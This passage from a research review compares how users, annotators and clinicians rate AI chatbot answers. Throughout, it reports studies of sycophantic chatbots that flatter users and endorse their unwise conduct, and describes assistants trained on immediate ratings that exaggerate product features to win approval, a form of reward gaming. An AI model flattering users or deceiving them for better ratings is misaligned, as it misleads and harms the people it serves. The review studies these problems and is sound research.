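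| Object of the rating | Agreement among annotators | Correlation with users |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Conversation so far | 0.26 | 0.36 |

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) gives slightly lower figures for the second row, 0.20 and 0.32. These are close to the correlation of 0.32 that Svikhnushina and Pu found between participants and outside readers for whole chatbot dialogues.

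The second row uses Interaction Quality, a scheme that Schmitt and colleagues published in 2012 with recordings from a spoken bus information service. Annotators keep a running score of the conversation. According to Bodigutla and colleagues, these scores are more reliable than the ratings users give at the end of a dialogue. However, reliable scores can still measure something other than the user's satisfaction, and the scheme wasn't reliable in the Alexa study, where conversations moved between subjects such as music and calendars.

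Disagreement among the annotators accounts for part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.36, because noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything. If *r* is the agreement between two annotators, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of three:

reliability of the average = 3r / (1 + 2r)

The annotators' scores have an estimated reliability of 0.98 for single responses and 0.51 for the conversation so far. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the matching reliability estimates what it would be if the annotators' scores contained no noise. This gives 0.77 for single responses and 0.50 for the conversation so far. This rough estimate suggests that noise explains some of the gap between the correlations, but that annotators still understand users' views of a conversation less well than their views of a single response.

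One likely reason is that annotators couldn't tell what the user was trying to do. When they marked the points at which the user moved on to a new goal, their agreement was only 0.16, not far above chance. A user who asks about the weather after trying to cancel an appointment knows whether the question serves a new goal or the old one, but an annotator may have to guess.

Even the 0.76 should be treated with some care, because the researchers told annotators to consider what the user did next, such as rephrasing a request or sounding frustrated. The annotators' ratings therefore partly reflected the user's own opinion. This is a sensible way to judge whether Alexa played the right song, but it would be a poor way to detect flattery, because a flattered user might well say thanks, and an annotator who took that as a sign of a good answer would rate the flattery more highly. The users in the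 study were also completing tasks that someone else had chosen, so they had little at stake.

### When the outsiders are equally expert

Counsellors also rate AI patients differently from other counsellors when they have a personal connection to them. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for making AI patients that trainee counsellors can practise on. An experienced counsellor talks to the AI patient and comments on its replies, and a language model turns the comments into rules, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. In the experiment, 25 counsellors each compared two versions of their patient, one based only on a written description and one that also followed their rules.

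Five of the 25 then acted as outside judges, reading transcripts from both versions in random order without knowing which was which. The table shows how much the rules raised ratings on seven-point scales, for the questions both groups answered.

| Rating | Counsellors who made the patient | Outside judges |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | +0.80 | +0.31 |
| Stayed in role | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Ready as a training partner | +0.64 | +0.39 |
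| Would recommend to novices | +0.52 | +0.38 |

The makers and the judges both thought the rules helped, but the judges saw less than half as much improvement in authenticity. The judges came from the same group as the makers, so a difference in expertise probably doesn't explain the gap.

The makers may have been biased, because they knew which version contained their own rules, and people tend to think well of something they have worked on. But they had also talked to the patient rather than reading a transcript, and each was trying to recreate a difficult client they remembered. Only the maker could say whether the likeness was good, because the judges could compare the patient only with clients in general.

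Counsellors differ about what clients are like. Under the rules, 14 of the patients were supposed to give short answers that held something back, while nine were supposed to give confused, disorganised ones. Twelve were supposed to look for solutions and three to avoid them. A judge could therefore mark down an accurate portrait of someone else's client because it didn't match the judge's own experience. Louie and colleagues found that the judges agreed less than the makers about which version was better, and that they paid attention to different rules. Separating the effect of pride of authorship from that of private knowledge would require the makers to rate the two versions without knowing which was which.

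### What only the user knows

The AI patients were recreations of remembered clients, but chatbot users also leave a lot unsaid when they ask about their own affairs. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked employees of a large technology company to spend about four weeks using a chatbot whenever they needed help. The 109 who completed the study rated the empathy of each reply in 695 of their own conversations. They could also explain their ratings, and in some comments they mentioned wishes they had never expressed to the chatbot.

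One participant marked replies down for not including videos, but hadn't asked for any. Another conversation began with "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot thought the user wanted to adopt a child, when they wanted to adopt a firmer but still kind style of leadership. An outside reader would probably forgive this mistake, and might not notice it until the user explained.

Users and outside raters can also judge tone differently. One participant told the chatbot that its seven suggestions for getting more done were overwhelming. It apologised and offered three simpler ones. A rater with a checklist might count the apology and the shorter list as signs of empathy, but the participant rated the reply "Poor" and called its empathy superficial. Users can also be too generous. Another participant took a disclaimer that some examples were "simplified" as evidence that the chatbot had considered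 the request from several angles.

There are no ratings from human outsiders to compare these with. Suh and colleagues instead gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked it to estimate how empathetic the user had found each conversation. Its estimates correlated with the users' ratings at 0.37. It matched the user's rating exactly on the five-level scale 49% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "very good". It was within one level 96% of the time, but always guessing "good" would have achieved 97%, because users rated few conversations poorly.

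A trained human might do better than GPT-4o, but no reader can tell that a user wants videos if the conversation never mentions them. When outsiders and users disagree about a personal conversation, we should therefore expect some of the disagreement to come from facts the outsiders lack rather than from flattery or poor judgement.

### What sways the user

Besides knowing more than outsiders, users bring preferences and expectations to a conversation that can change how the same kind of reply feels.

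Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. In two experiments, the researchers then assigned the partner at random, so many people didn't get the one they preferred. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a person, and they rated the conversation after five minutes of text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

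People who chose the AI and got it felt more empathy from it than people who asked for a human and got the AI. Shi and colleagues then used a language model to code how empathetic the AI's replies were, and found no difference between the two groups (p = 0.98). They conclude that whether people got the partner they chose affected how they experienced the replies rather than the replies themselves.

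This result may help explain why outside readers and participants in a conversation have sometimes disagreed about whether AI or human replies are more empathetic. Shi and colleagues cite newer studies in which the people receiving support also preferred the AI's replies. In their own experiments, empathy ratings depended on which partner people had chosen. Among those who had chosen the AI, people who got it rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than people who got a human rated theirs. Among those who had chosen a human, empathy ratings didn't differ significantly between AI and human partners.

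The experiments don't show that choosing a partner makes replies feel more empathetic, because the researchers could randomly assign partners but not choices. People who chose AI already expected it to be less judgemental and better at giving advice, and those expectations alone could explain the result. Getting the requested partner isn't enough by itself either, because it didn't raise conversation ratings among people who asked for a human.

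Another weak point is that a language model did the coding, and GPT-4o's poor results in SENSE-7 suggest that such models can miss much of what users respond to. People who wanted to talk to an AI may also have opened up more and so got replies that suited them better, even if those replies were coded as no more empathetic.

If the effect is real, it matters for feedback buttons, because most people who rate an answer in ChatGPT or Claude chose to use the product, while annotators read whatever conversations they are given. Trying AI may also make more people willing to use it. After one conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

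Feeling understood may also sway users, whereas an outsider can only judge whether the user should have felt understood. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask an AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family by 0.37 points out of 7. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of that shift, while becoming more certain did not account for it. The analysis can't prove that feeling understood caused the shift, and the percentages for the different explanations overlap.

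The evidence that people rate an answer higher because it justifies their own conduct is indirect, though this seems the most obvious bias, since answers are often about what the user did. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised quality ratings about as much in their experiment on people's own conflicts as in their first experiment, on imagined ones. If having something to defend made people much keener on agreement, we would expect a larger effect in the real conflicts. But the comparison isn't a clean test, because one experiment used a live chat and the other a single reply, and people in the real conflicts may often have been right. Those who imagined a dispute also put themselves in the asker's place, so they weren't judging as bystanders.

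People seem to value different things when they consider AI in general than when an assistant disagrees with them. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people asked what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. The survey was about AI in general, so nobody's own opinion was being challenged. Naveed and Fain's participants did have their views challenged, and they gave lower ratings to the assistant that disagreed most readily. The two studies had different participants, so the contrast suggests that people's attitudes change but doesn't demonstrate it.

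### What sways the observer

Observers aren't necessarily neutral, even though they have no conduct of their own to defend. In the search study, when the three annotators revised their ratings, the group was more likely to move towards a single lower score than towards a single higher one. Chu and colleagues suggest that the low scorer had often noticed a fault, and that rereading made them surer of it. A specific fault is also easier to argue for than a general impression that the conversation went well. A panel that discusses every case until it agrees could therefore end up stricter than its members were individually.

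Observers also don't have to wait for a bad answer, act on it or go without the information they needed, which may be why the annotators were more patient with short replies than users were. When a transcript leaves something out, observers have to assume what is typical, as the counsellors did when they judged a portrait of somebody else's client.

These habits could help or hinder a reader in judging flattery. A reader looking for faults may be quick to object to undeserved praise, but might also object to reassurance that the user badly needed for reasons the transcript doesn't mention. A reader who follows the user's reactions could miss the flattery.

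Some research on flattery between people focuses on onlookers. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI sycophancy, cites Chan and Sengupta's *Observing Flattery* (2013), which treats the onlooker's reaction as a matter of social comparison. Those findings might not apply to annotators reading a stranger's chat, who have less reason to compare themselves with the person being complimented than a colleague in the same office would.

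### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had the same people rate flattering AI answers both as the person who asked and as a bystander. *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, published in March 2026, relied on third-person perceptions and left the difference between first- and third-person views to future research.

Such an experiment could use replies like those in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants perceived more sycophancy as validation increased, but their trust in the AI and their opinion of its competence did not keep rising. If askers and bystanders both rated these replies, researchers could see whether askers fail to notice the flattery or notice it and like the reply anyway.

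In the simplest design, each participant would describe a conflict of their own and rate a flattering and a candid reply to it. They would then rate a flattering and a candid reply to another participant's conflict, using the same questions. Half would do the two parts in the opposite order. The effect of involvement would be:

(own flattering − own candid) − (other's flattering − other's candid)

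Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate flattering replies 5.5 and candid ones 5.0 when the conflict is their own, but 4.4 and 4.7 when it is someone else's. The effect is the difference between those two gaps, 0.5 − (−0.3), or 0.8 points. The same people rate both conflicts, so differences in generosity or training between groups can't explain the result.

Participants would still know more about their own conflict, so the researchers could ask each person for any background that seemed relevant, then show it to half of the bystanders. If the extra facts brought the bystanders' ratings closer to the asker's, missing information would explain part of the gap. If the gap were close to zero, people would like flattery just as much when it was aimed at a stranger, and developers who replaced users with lay readers would still reward flattery.

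## Do users change their minds after reflection?

Users lower their ratings sharply when they learn that an answer misled them. If nothing reveals a mistake, they keep rating an agreeable AI higher for at least three weeks, although the appeal of a very friendly manner fades sooner. These findings come from people who kept using an AI or who found out how its advice turned out, so they don't show what happens when someone just thinks an answer over.

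### Three weeks with an agreeable AI

In May 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published five studies of sycophantic AI, including the three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who were assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it and rated each one. They chose from 16 subjects, each involving something possibly unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The AI's agreement was therefore more likely to be undeserved than in Cheng and colleagues' live chats.

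Participants consistently found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood as the weeks went on, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. The preference survived repeated use, which suggests that people did not learn to discount the flattery. But because participants were rating the conversation they had just finished, the ratings don't show whether they still approved of the first week's advice in the third week.

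People in the trial also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions, which averaged 5.51 out of 7 for those with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seemed less satisfying because the AI came so close to matching it. On average, participants felt better understood by people than by their AI, but the difference was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic AI, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one.

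The drop in satisfaction is small, and the measure was preregistered as exploratory, so the finding needs confirmation in another trial. The neutral AI was also unusual, because GPT-4o wrote its replies normally and a second step removed any validating language. An ordinary chatbot is more agreeable than that, so switching from one to a sycophantic AI might make less difference.

### Friendliness wears off

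Some of an AI's appeal fades over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and expressed interest in getting to know the user. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

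After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points higher for engagement than the colder ones, on a scale of 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the colder ones. People rated the two about equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

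This is consistent with the lasting preference for sycophantic AI. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the model was, not how much it agreed with users, and a friendly model can still disagree. Users' enthusiasm for the friendlier versions shrank, but those versions kept a small lead to the end. The decline may have come from the novelty wearing off, which can happen without users reconsidering what the AI told them.

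People can also grow more attached to an AI while enjoying it less. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. By the researchers' classification, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A developer who treated return visits as a sign of approval would misread these users. The relationship-seeking versions also produced no measurable benefit to emotional or social health over the month.

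A user's first rating of an AI seems to depend partly on how new the AI is to them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure had a larger effect on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed than personalised answers did.

### What people choose and what they say they want

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 participants to each describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, labelled only as Models A, B and C. After trying all three, 54.6% said they would most like to continue talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

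People who picked the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective. This suggests that the sycophantic AI stood out for making people feel understood, but it doesn't mean that those who chose it thought its advice was poor.

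Choosing between three answers takes more thought than giving one a thumbs-up, and here 45% of people preferred an AI that didn't set out to agree with them. But participants had exchanged only three turns with each AI and hadn't acted on anything it said. Someone might choose the most understanding AI after ten minutes, then regret that choice after following its advice to end a friendship.

These choices seem to conflict with what people say they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), the survey that Naveed and Fain cite, analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries who had described in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter.

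However, the survey recorded quick answers rather than careful reflection. Respondents typically took 13 minutes to answer about 20 questions, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the results "top of mind" preferences. Half the respondents didn't mention truthfulness, and those who did meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Sorting the answers also required judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49).

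Someone can also want the truth and sincerely prefer a flattering answer, because they think it is true. A person who believes they were right in a quarrel will probably think an AI that agrees with them is telling the truth. To find out whether people abandon their stated values, researchers would have to ask people what they want from an AI, let them use it, and then ask the same people whether its answers met that standard.

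Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar contrast for emotional support. In their first study, people said that understanding and validation mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI, while practical advice mattered about equally from both. Yet in a different group, feeling understood was what distinguished those who later chose the sycophantic AI. Because the groups were different, the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. People may not know that they want understanding from a chatbot until one provides it.

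### When users learn the outcome

The clearest change of mind comes from an experiment on shopping advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. If *U* is how good an outcome is for the user, the two kinds of rating correspond roughly to:

immediate rating = average of *U* over the outcomes the user expects

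hindsight rating = average of *U* over the outcomes that are actually likely

In an invented example, a television is worth +1 to a buyer if it has the resolution they need and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot exaggerates, leaving the buyer 90% sure that the television is suitable, so they value the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance is only 20%, the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Further exaggeration could raise the buyer's estimate but not the real value, so training on immediate ratings rewards exaggeration.

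Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model as shopping assistants, one on immediate feedback, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. They call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In both cases, a larger language model played the customer and supplied the feedback.

They then tested the assistants on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about products whose features they couldn't see. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

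| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Before they saw the outcome, participants rated the two assistants almost equally, even though the one trained on immediate feedback led people to worse decisions on average. An A/B test that used these ratings would have missed the difference. That assistant's first ratings also had no significant correlation with the value of the decision. After participants saw the outcome, its average rating fell by more than a point, while the other assistant's rating barely changed.

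The second rating came in the same session, so the change was due to new information rather than time. The participants risked none of their own money, and the requirement made a mistake obvious. The experiment is good evidence that people mark an answer down once they can see that it misled them, but it provides little evidence about advice whose results are ambiguous, such as advice on a family quarrel, where people rarely find out who was right.

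The training method had less effect on sycophancy elsewhere. On one benchmark, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the RLHF version 0.700 and the RLHS version 0.667. The differences are small, and a model trained on hindsight about purchases wouldn't necessarily learn when to challenge someone's account of an argument.

Real outcomes also depend on luck. A doctor may recommend a treatment that works for nine patients in ten, and the tenth may blame the advice. Hindsight improves a user's judgement only if the outcome reveals something about the quality of the answer. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem because their participants learned whether a product had the feature they needed, and the assistant could have told them that before they bought it.

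### Does following the advice make people better off?

For personal advice, researchers can measure later well-being instead of asking whether an answer was right. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a representative sample of 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. The researchers measured well-being before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later.

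At the follow-up, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had acted on the advice. In the control group, 60% had followed a suggestion about their hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower among those who had discussed a problem than in the control group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared, and well-being was roughly back to its starting level.

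At the follow-up, participants also said, on a five-point scale, whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher than those who hadn't, but the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. The difference may arise because acting on any suggestion is satisfying, or because people who like to make changes also tend to report improvement. In either case, a favourable rating weeks later wouldn't prove that the advice had solved the problem.

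GPT-4o's advice was not generally bad by professional standards. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors graded sample answers, and the researchers trained a small model on those grades to catch harmful messages. After checking the flagged messages by hand, they judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful, and the filter kept these from participants. Advice can therefore pass a safety check and persuade users to act on it without making a measurable difference to their well-being.

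But the trial can't show whether people come to recognise bad advice over time, because participants received so little of it. It also had no group that didn't talk to an AI, so we don't know how people with the same problems would have fared without a conversation. Luettgau and colleagues found no overall link between sycophancy and following the advice. In an exploratory analysis of separate types of sycophancy, people were more likely to follow the advice after conversations with more flattery, but people who invite flattery may also take advice more readily.

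*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 active users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Other differences between users could explain this result, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use a companion and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't return, although the analysis included a statistical correction for the dropouts. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Some may have changed their minds about AI companionship, but people also stop using products for other reasons.

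### What reflection can miss

Users can correct a rating on reflection only if they have reason to doubt the answer. Claude's users, for instance, gave low ratings when they regretted acting on its advice, but above-average ratings when they had apparently adopted a false belief.

An AI's agreement may also make users less likely to doubt its answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people became more certain after talking to an agreeable AI and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. People who feel more certain have less reason to check what the AI said. But it isn't clear that the effect builds up over time. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic AI were not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one, and they didn't rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person.

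In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with an AI that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a longer banner that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Compared with people who saw no banner, both groups trusted the AI less, found it less objective and were less likely to say they would return. Only the longer warning lowered ratings of the answers' quality.

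Neither warning significantly changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that people might value an AI's support less once they could see that it was sycophantic. The new experiment supports this, but also suggests that people can think less of the AI and still keep the belief it encouraged. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood, and that feeling may be how the AI influenced them.

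The difference between the two effects is less certain than the paper's title implies. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and certainty about being in the right by a similar 0.08 to 0.09, which wasn't. The data are still compatible with a fall in certainty of about 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting. A generic banner is also a weak prompt to reflect, since it doesn't tell users which of the AI's statements to question.

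None of these experiments had specialists judge the same answers that users reconsidered, so they can't show whether reflection brings users closer to the experts' judgement. It probably does when they disagree about a fact that the user later discovers. A patient who learns that a chatbot confused insulin with a painkiller will presumably side with the pharmacologist. On other points, the user may have no reason to change their mind. For example, a young person who fully understood an answer won't come to agree with an expert that its words were too difficult.

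Researchers could test whether reflection alone changes users' minds by having them rate an answer twice, a week apart and with no new information, and then a third time after reading a specialist's comments. If only the third rating changed, developers would gain little from just delaying the survey.

Even this test would miss some effects. In the three-week trial, the researchers could detect the lower satisfaction with human company only by comparing two randomly assigned groups. Neither a participant who thought hard about their own experience nor a specialist who read their conversations could know how satisfied the participant would have been with human company after using a different AI.

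## How far do experts agree, and are they right?

Mental health experts agree poorly when they rate the general quality of AI answers, but fairly well when they answer narrow questions about safety. Neither result shows that the experts are right, because the studies that measured agreement didn't follow real users to see how the answers affected them. Poor agreement also makes it harder to compare experts with users, since one expert's rating can depend more on the expert, or on chance, than on the answer.

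### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages, which described problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis at three levels of severity. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then independently rated every answer on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

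The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's ratings, along with each psychiatrist's average rating. On every scale 5 is the best score, so a 5 for harm means the psychiatrist foresaw no harm.

| Scale | ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
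| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for all the scales together was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variance came from differences between the answers. Jafari and colleagues use guidelines under which an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

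The low figures for harm don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists often disagreed about which answers were dangerous. Their average scores were close to the top of the scale, and when answers vary so little, an ICC can be low even if raters give similar scores. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) may show the same effect. It compared AI judges' scores for nine models with human experts' scores. The experts' average safety scores for the models were all between 4.46 and 4.96, and the AI judges' ICCs with the experts were only 0.26 to 0.69. For guidance, where the models' averages ranged from 3.07 to 4.51, the ICCs were 0.85 to 0.95. These ICCs aren't comparable with the psychiatrists' ICCs for single answers, because they use each model's average score over 1,000 conversations.

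The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation between raters of 0.602 points on a five-point scale. Answers about suicidal thoughts were next at 0.598, although Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest about suicide and self-harm. Disagreement was lowest for answers about ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points.

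### What each psychiatrist valued

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings and concluded that the disagreement came from three clinical frameworks, each coherent and defensible, rather than from measurement error.

Psychiatrist A put safety first and usually passed an answer that avoided harm, even if it missed a chance to do more. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and stage of development, because an answer that suits one community might be wrong for another.

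Their views on boundaries differed most clearly. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did this, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A thought an answer set appropriate boundaries if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both could explain their scores, and more practice with the scale wouldn't necessarily have changed either view.

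### Frameworks or noise?

Judging from the interviews, some of the disagreement was probably principled, but we can't tell from this study how much. It had only one psychiatrist for each framework, so we can't separate the effect of the framework from that person's general strictness or habits. The researchers also used the interviews to explain the patterns in the ratings, and people can usually give sensible reasons for a score, even a score they wouldn't give again a week later.

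A more serious gap is that nobody rated the same answer twice. Suppose a psychiatrist rated all 360 answers again and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.5. Scores from a second psychiatrist with the same standards and as much noise in their ratings would also correlate with the first psychiatrist's at only about 0.5. If the repeat scores correlated at 0.9 instead, noise could explain little of the disagreement, and the case for differing frameworks would be much stronger.

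Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording of the scales. On the boundaries scale, a score of 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. To score a 4, the answer must clearly state the AI's role and recommend professional care where warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI fits neither description, so A could reasonably score it higher and C lower. If the researchers had asked about disclaimers and referrals separately, A and C might have agreed on both facts but still disagreed about which mattered more.

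The statistics on boundaries are also less striking than they look. Jafari and colleagues report that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, so A's score made little difference. They also found a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 here and took it to mean that one rater scored high when others scored low. Alpha can be negative without any such reversal. If one judge always gives 4 and another always gives 2, alpha is close to −1, although neither judge is distinguishing between the answers.

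Another part of the argument conflicts with the study's own harm scale. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the answers as more harmful and less therapeutic than the others did, and treat this as evidence of a unified outlook. But C gave the highest harm scores of the three, and on the published scale higher scores mean less harm. C may have considered the answers safe but inadequate, which could also be a coherent view, though not the one the researchers describe.

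A table of eight scores can reflect far fewer than eight separate judgements. Psychiatrist B's ratings for empathy and for boundaries correlated at 0.90, even though warmth and disclaimers are different things, so B may have based both scores largely on an overall impression. Across all three psychiatrists, ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91.

The psychiatrists also saw only one message and one answer. B pointed out that each of them had to imagine the person receiving the answer and might imagine someone different. More background might reduce the disagreement caused by this missing information, even if no one changed their clinical philosophy.

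Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because experts might conform to the group. But in the search study by Chu and colleagues, annotators agreed a little more after rereading the conversations alone, before anyone could influence them, so some disagreement is avoidable. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say other panels need to replicate it.

### Better agreement on a narrower question

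Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement on VERA-MH, a test of how safely chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. Six clinicians from Spring Health, the company behind the test, rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three clinicians per conversation. They judged five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk and guided the user to human help. They rated each aspect "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" or "Not Relevant".

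The clinicians reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, which means their agreement was about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect. Two clinicians who rated the same conversation chose the same category about 83% of the time. They would have agreed about 28% of the time by chance, given how often they used each category.

Still, in about 5% of comparisons between two clinicians, one chose "Best Practice" and the other "High Potential for Harm". This can easily happen because, under the scoring rules, the worst fault determines the rating. If two clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot asked clearly enough about suicidal thoughts, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

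Narrow questions probably account for much of the high agreement. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, each leading to one of the ratings. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which an AI judge answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. It reports that this kind of structure made clinicians more consistent with one another and with AI judges.

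The form also settles some questions that divided the psychiatrists. Under VERA-MH's rules, a chatbot that doesn't tell or remind the user that it is an AI gets "Suboptimal" for boundaries. A clinician who thinks a referral is enough can apply this rule correctly without agreeing with it, so high agreement shows that the clinicians understood the rule, but not that they would all have chosen it.

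Other features of the study made agreement more likely. The clinicians worked for the same company, trained together and got feedback after each set of 30 conversations. The conversations also varied more in quality than the psychiatrists' answers, with 31% of ratings at "Best Practice" and 24% at "High Potential for Harm". Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and culture may have raised agreement, and that clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

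The overall figure of 0.77 also doesn't show how well the clinicians would agree about flattery, because it combines all five aspects. One of these, supportive conversation, covers validation that could cause or reinforce harm, but it also covers blame, dismissiveness and jargon. Clinicians could agree that a chatbot failed to give a crisis number and still disagree about when sympathy becomes over-validation.

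### Why the figures aren't directly comparable

A third study tested agreement about whole counselling sessions. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which one AI played the counsellor and another the client. Eight to ten experts rated each session. They had no joint training in the rating scales, because the researchers wanted their separate professional judgements.

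In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

| Source | What the experts judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Single answers, on eight scales | ICC for one rater | 0.087 to 0.295 |
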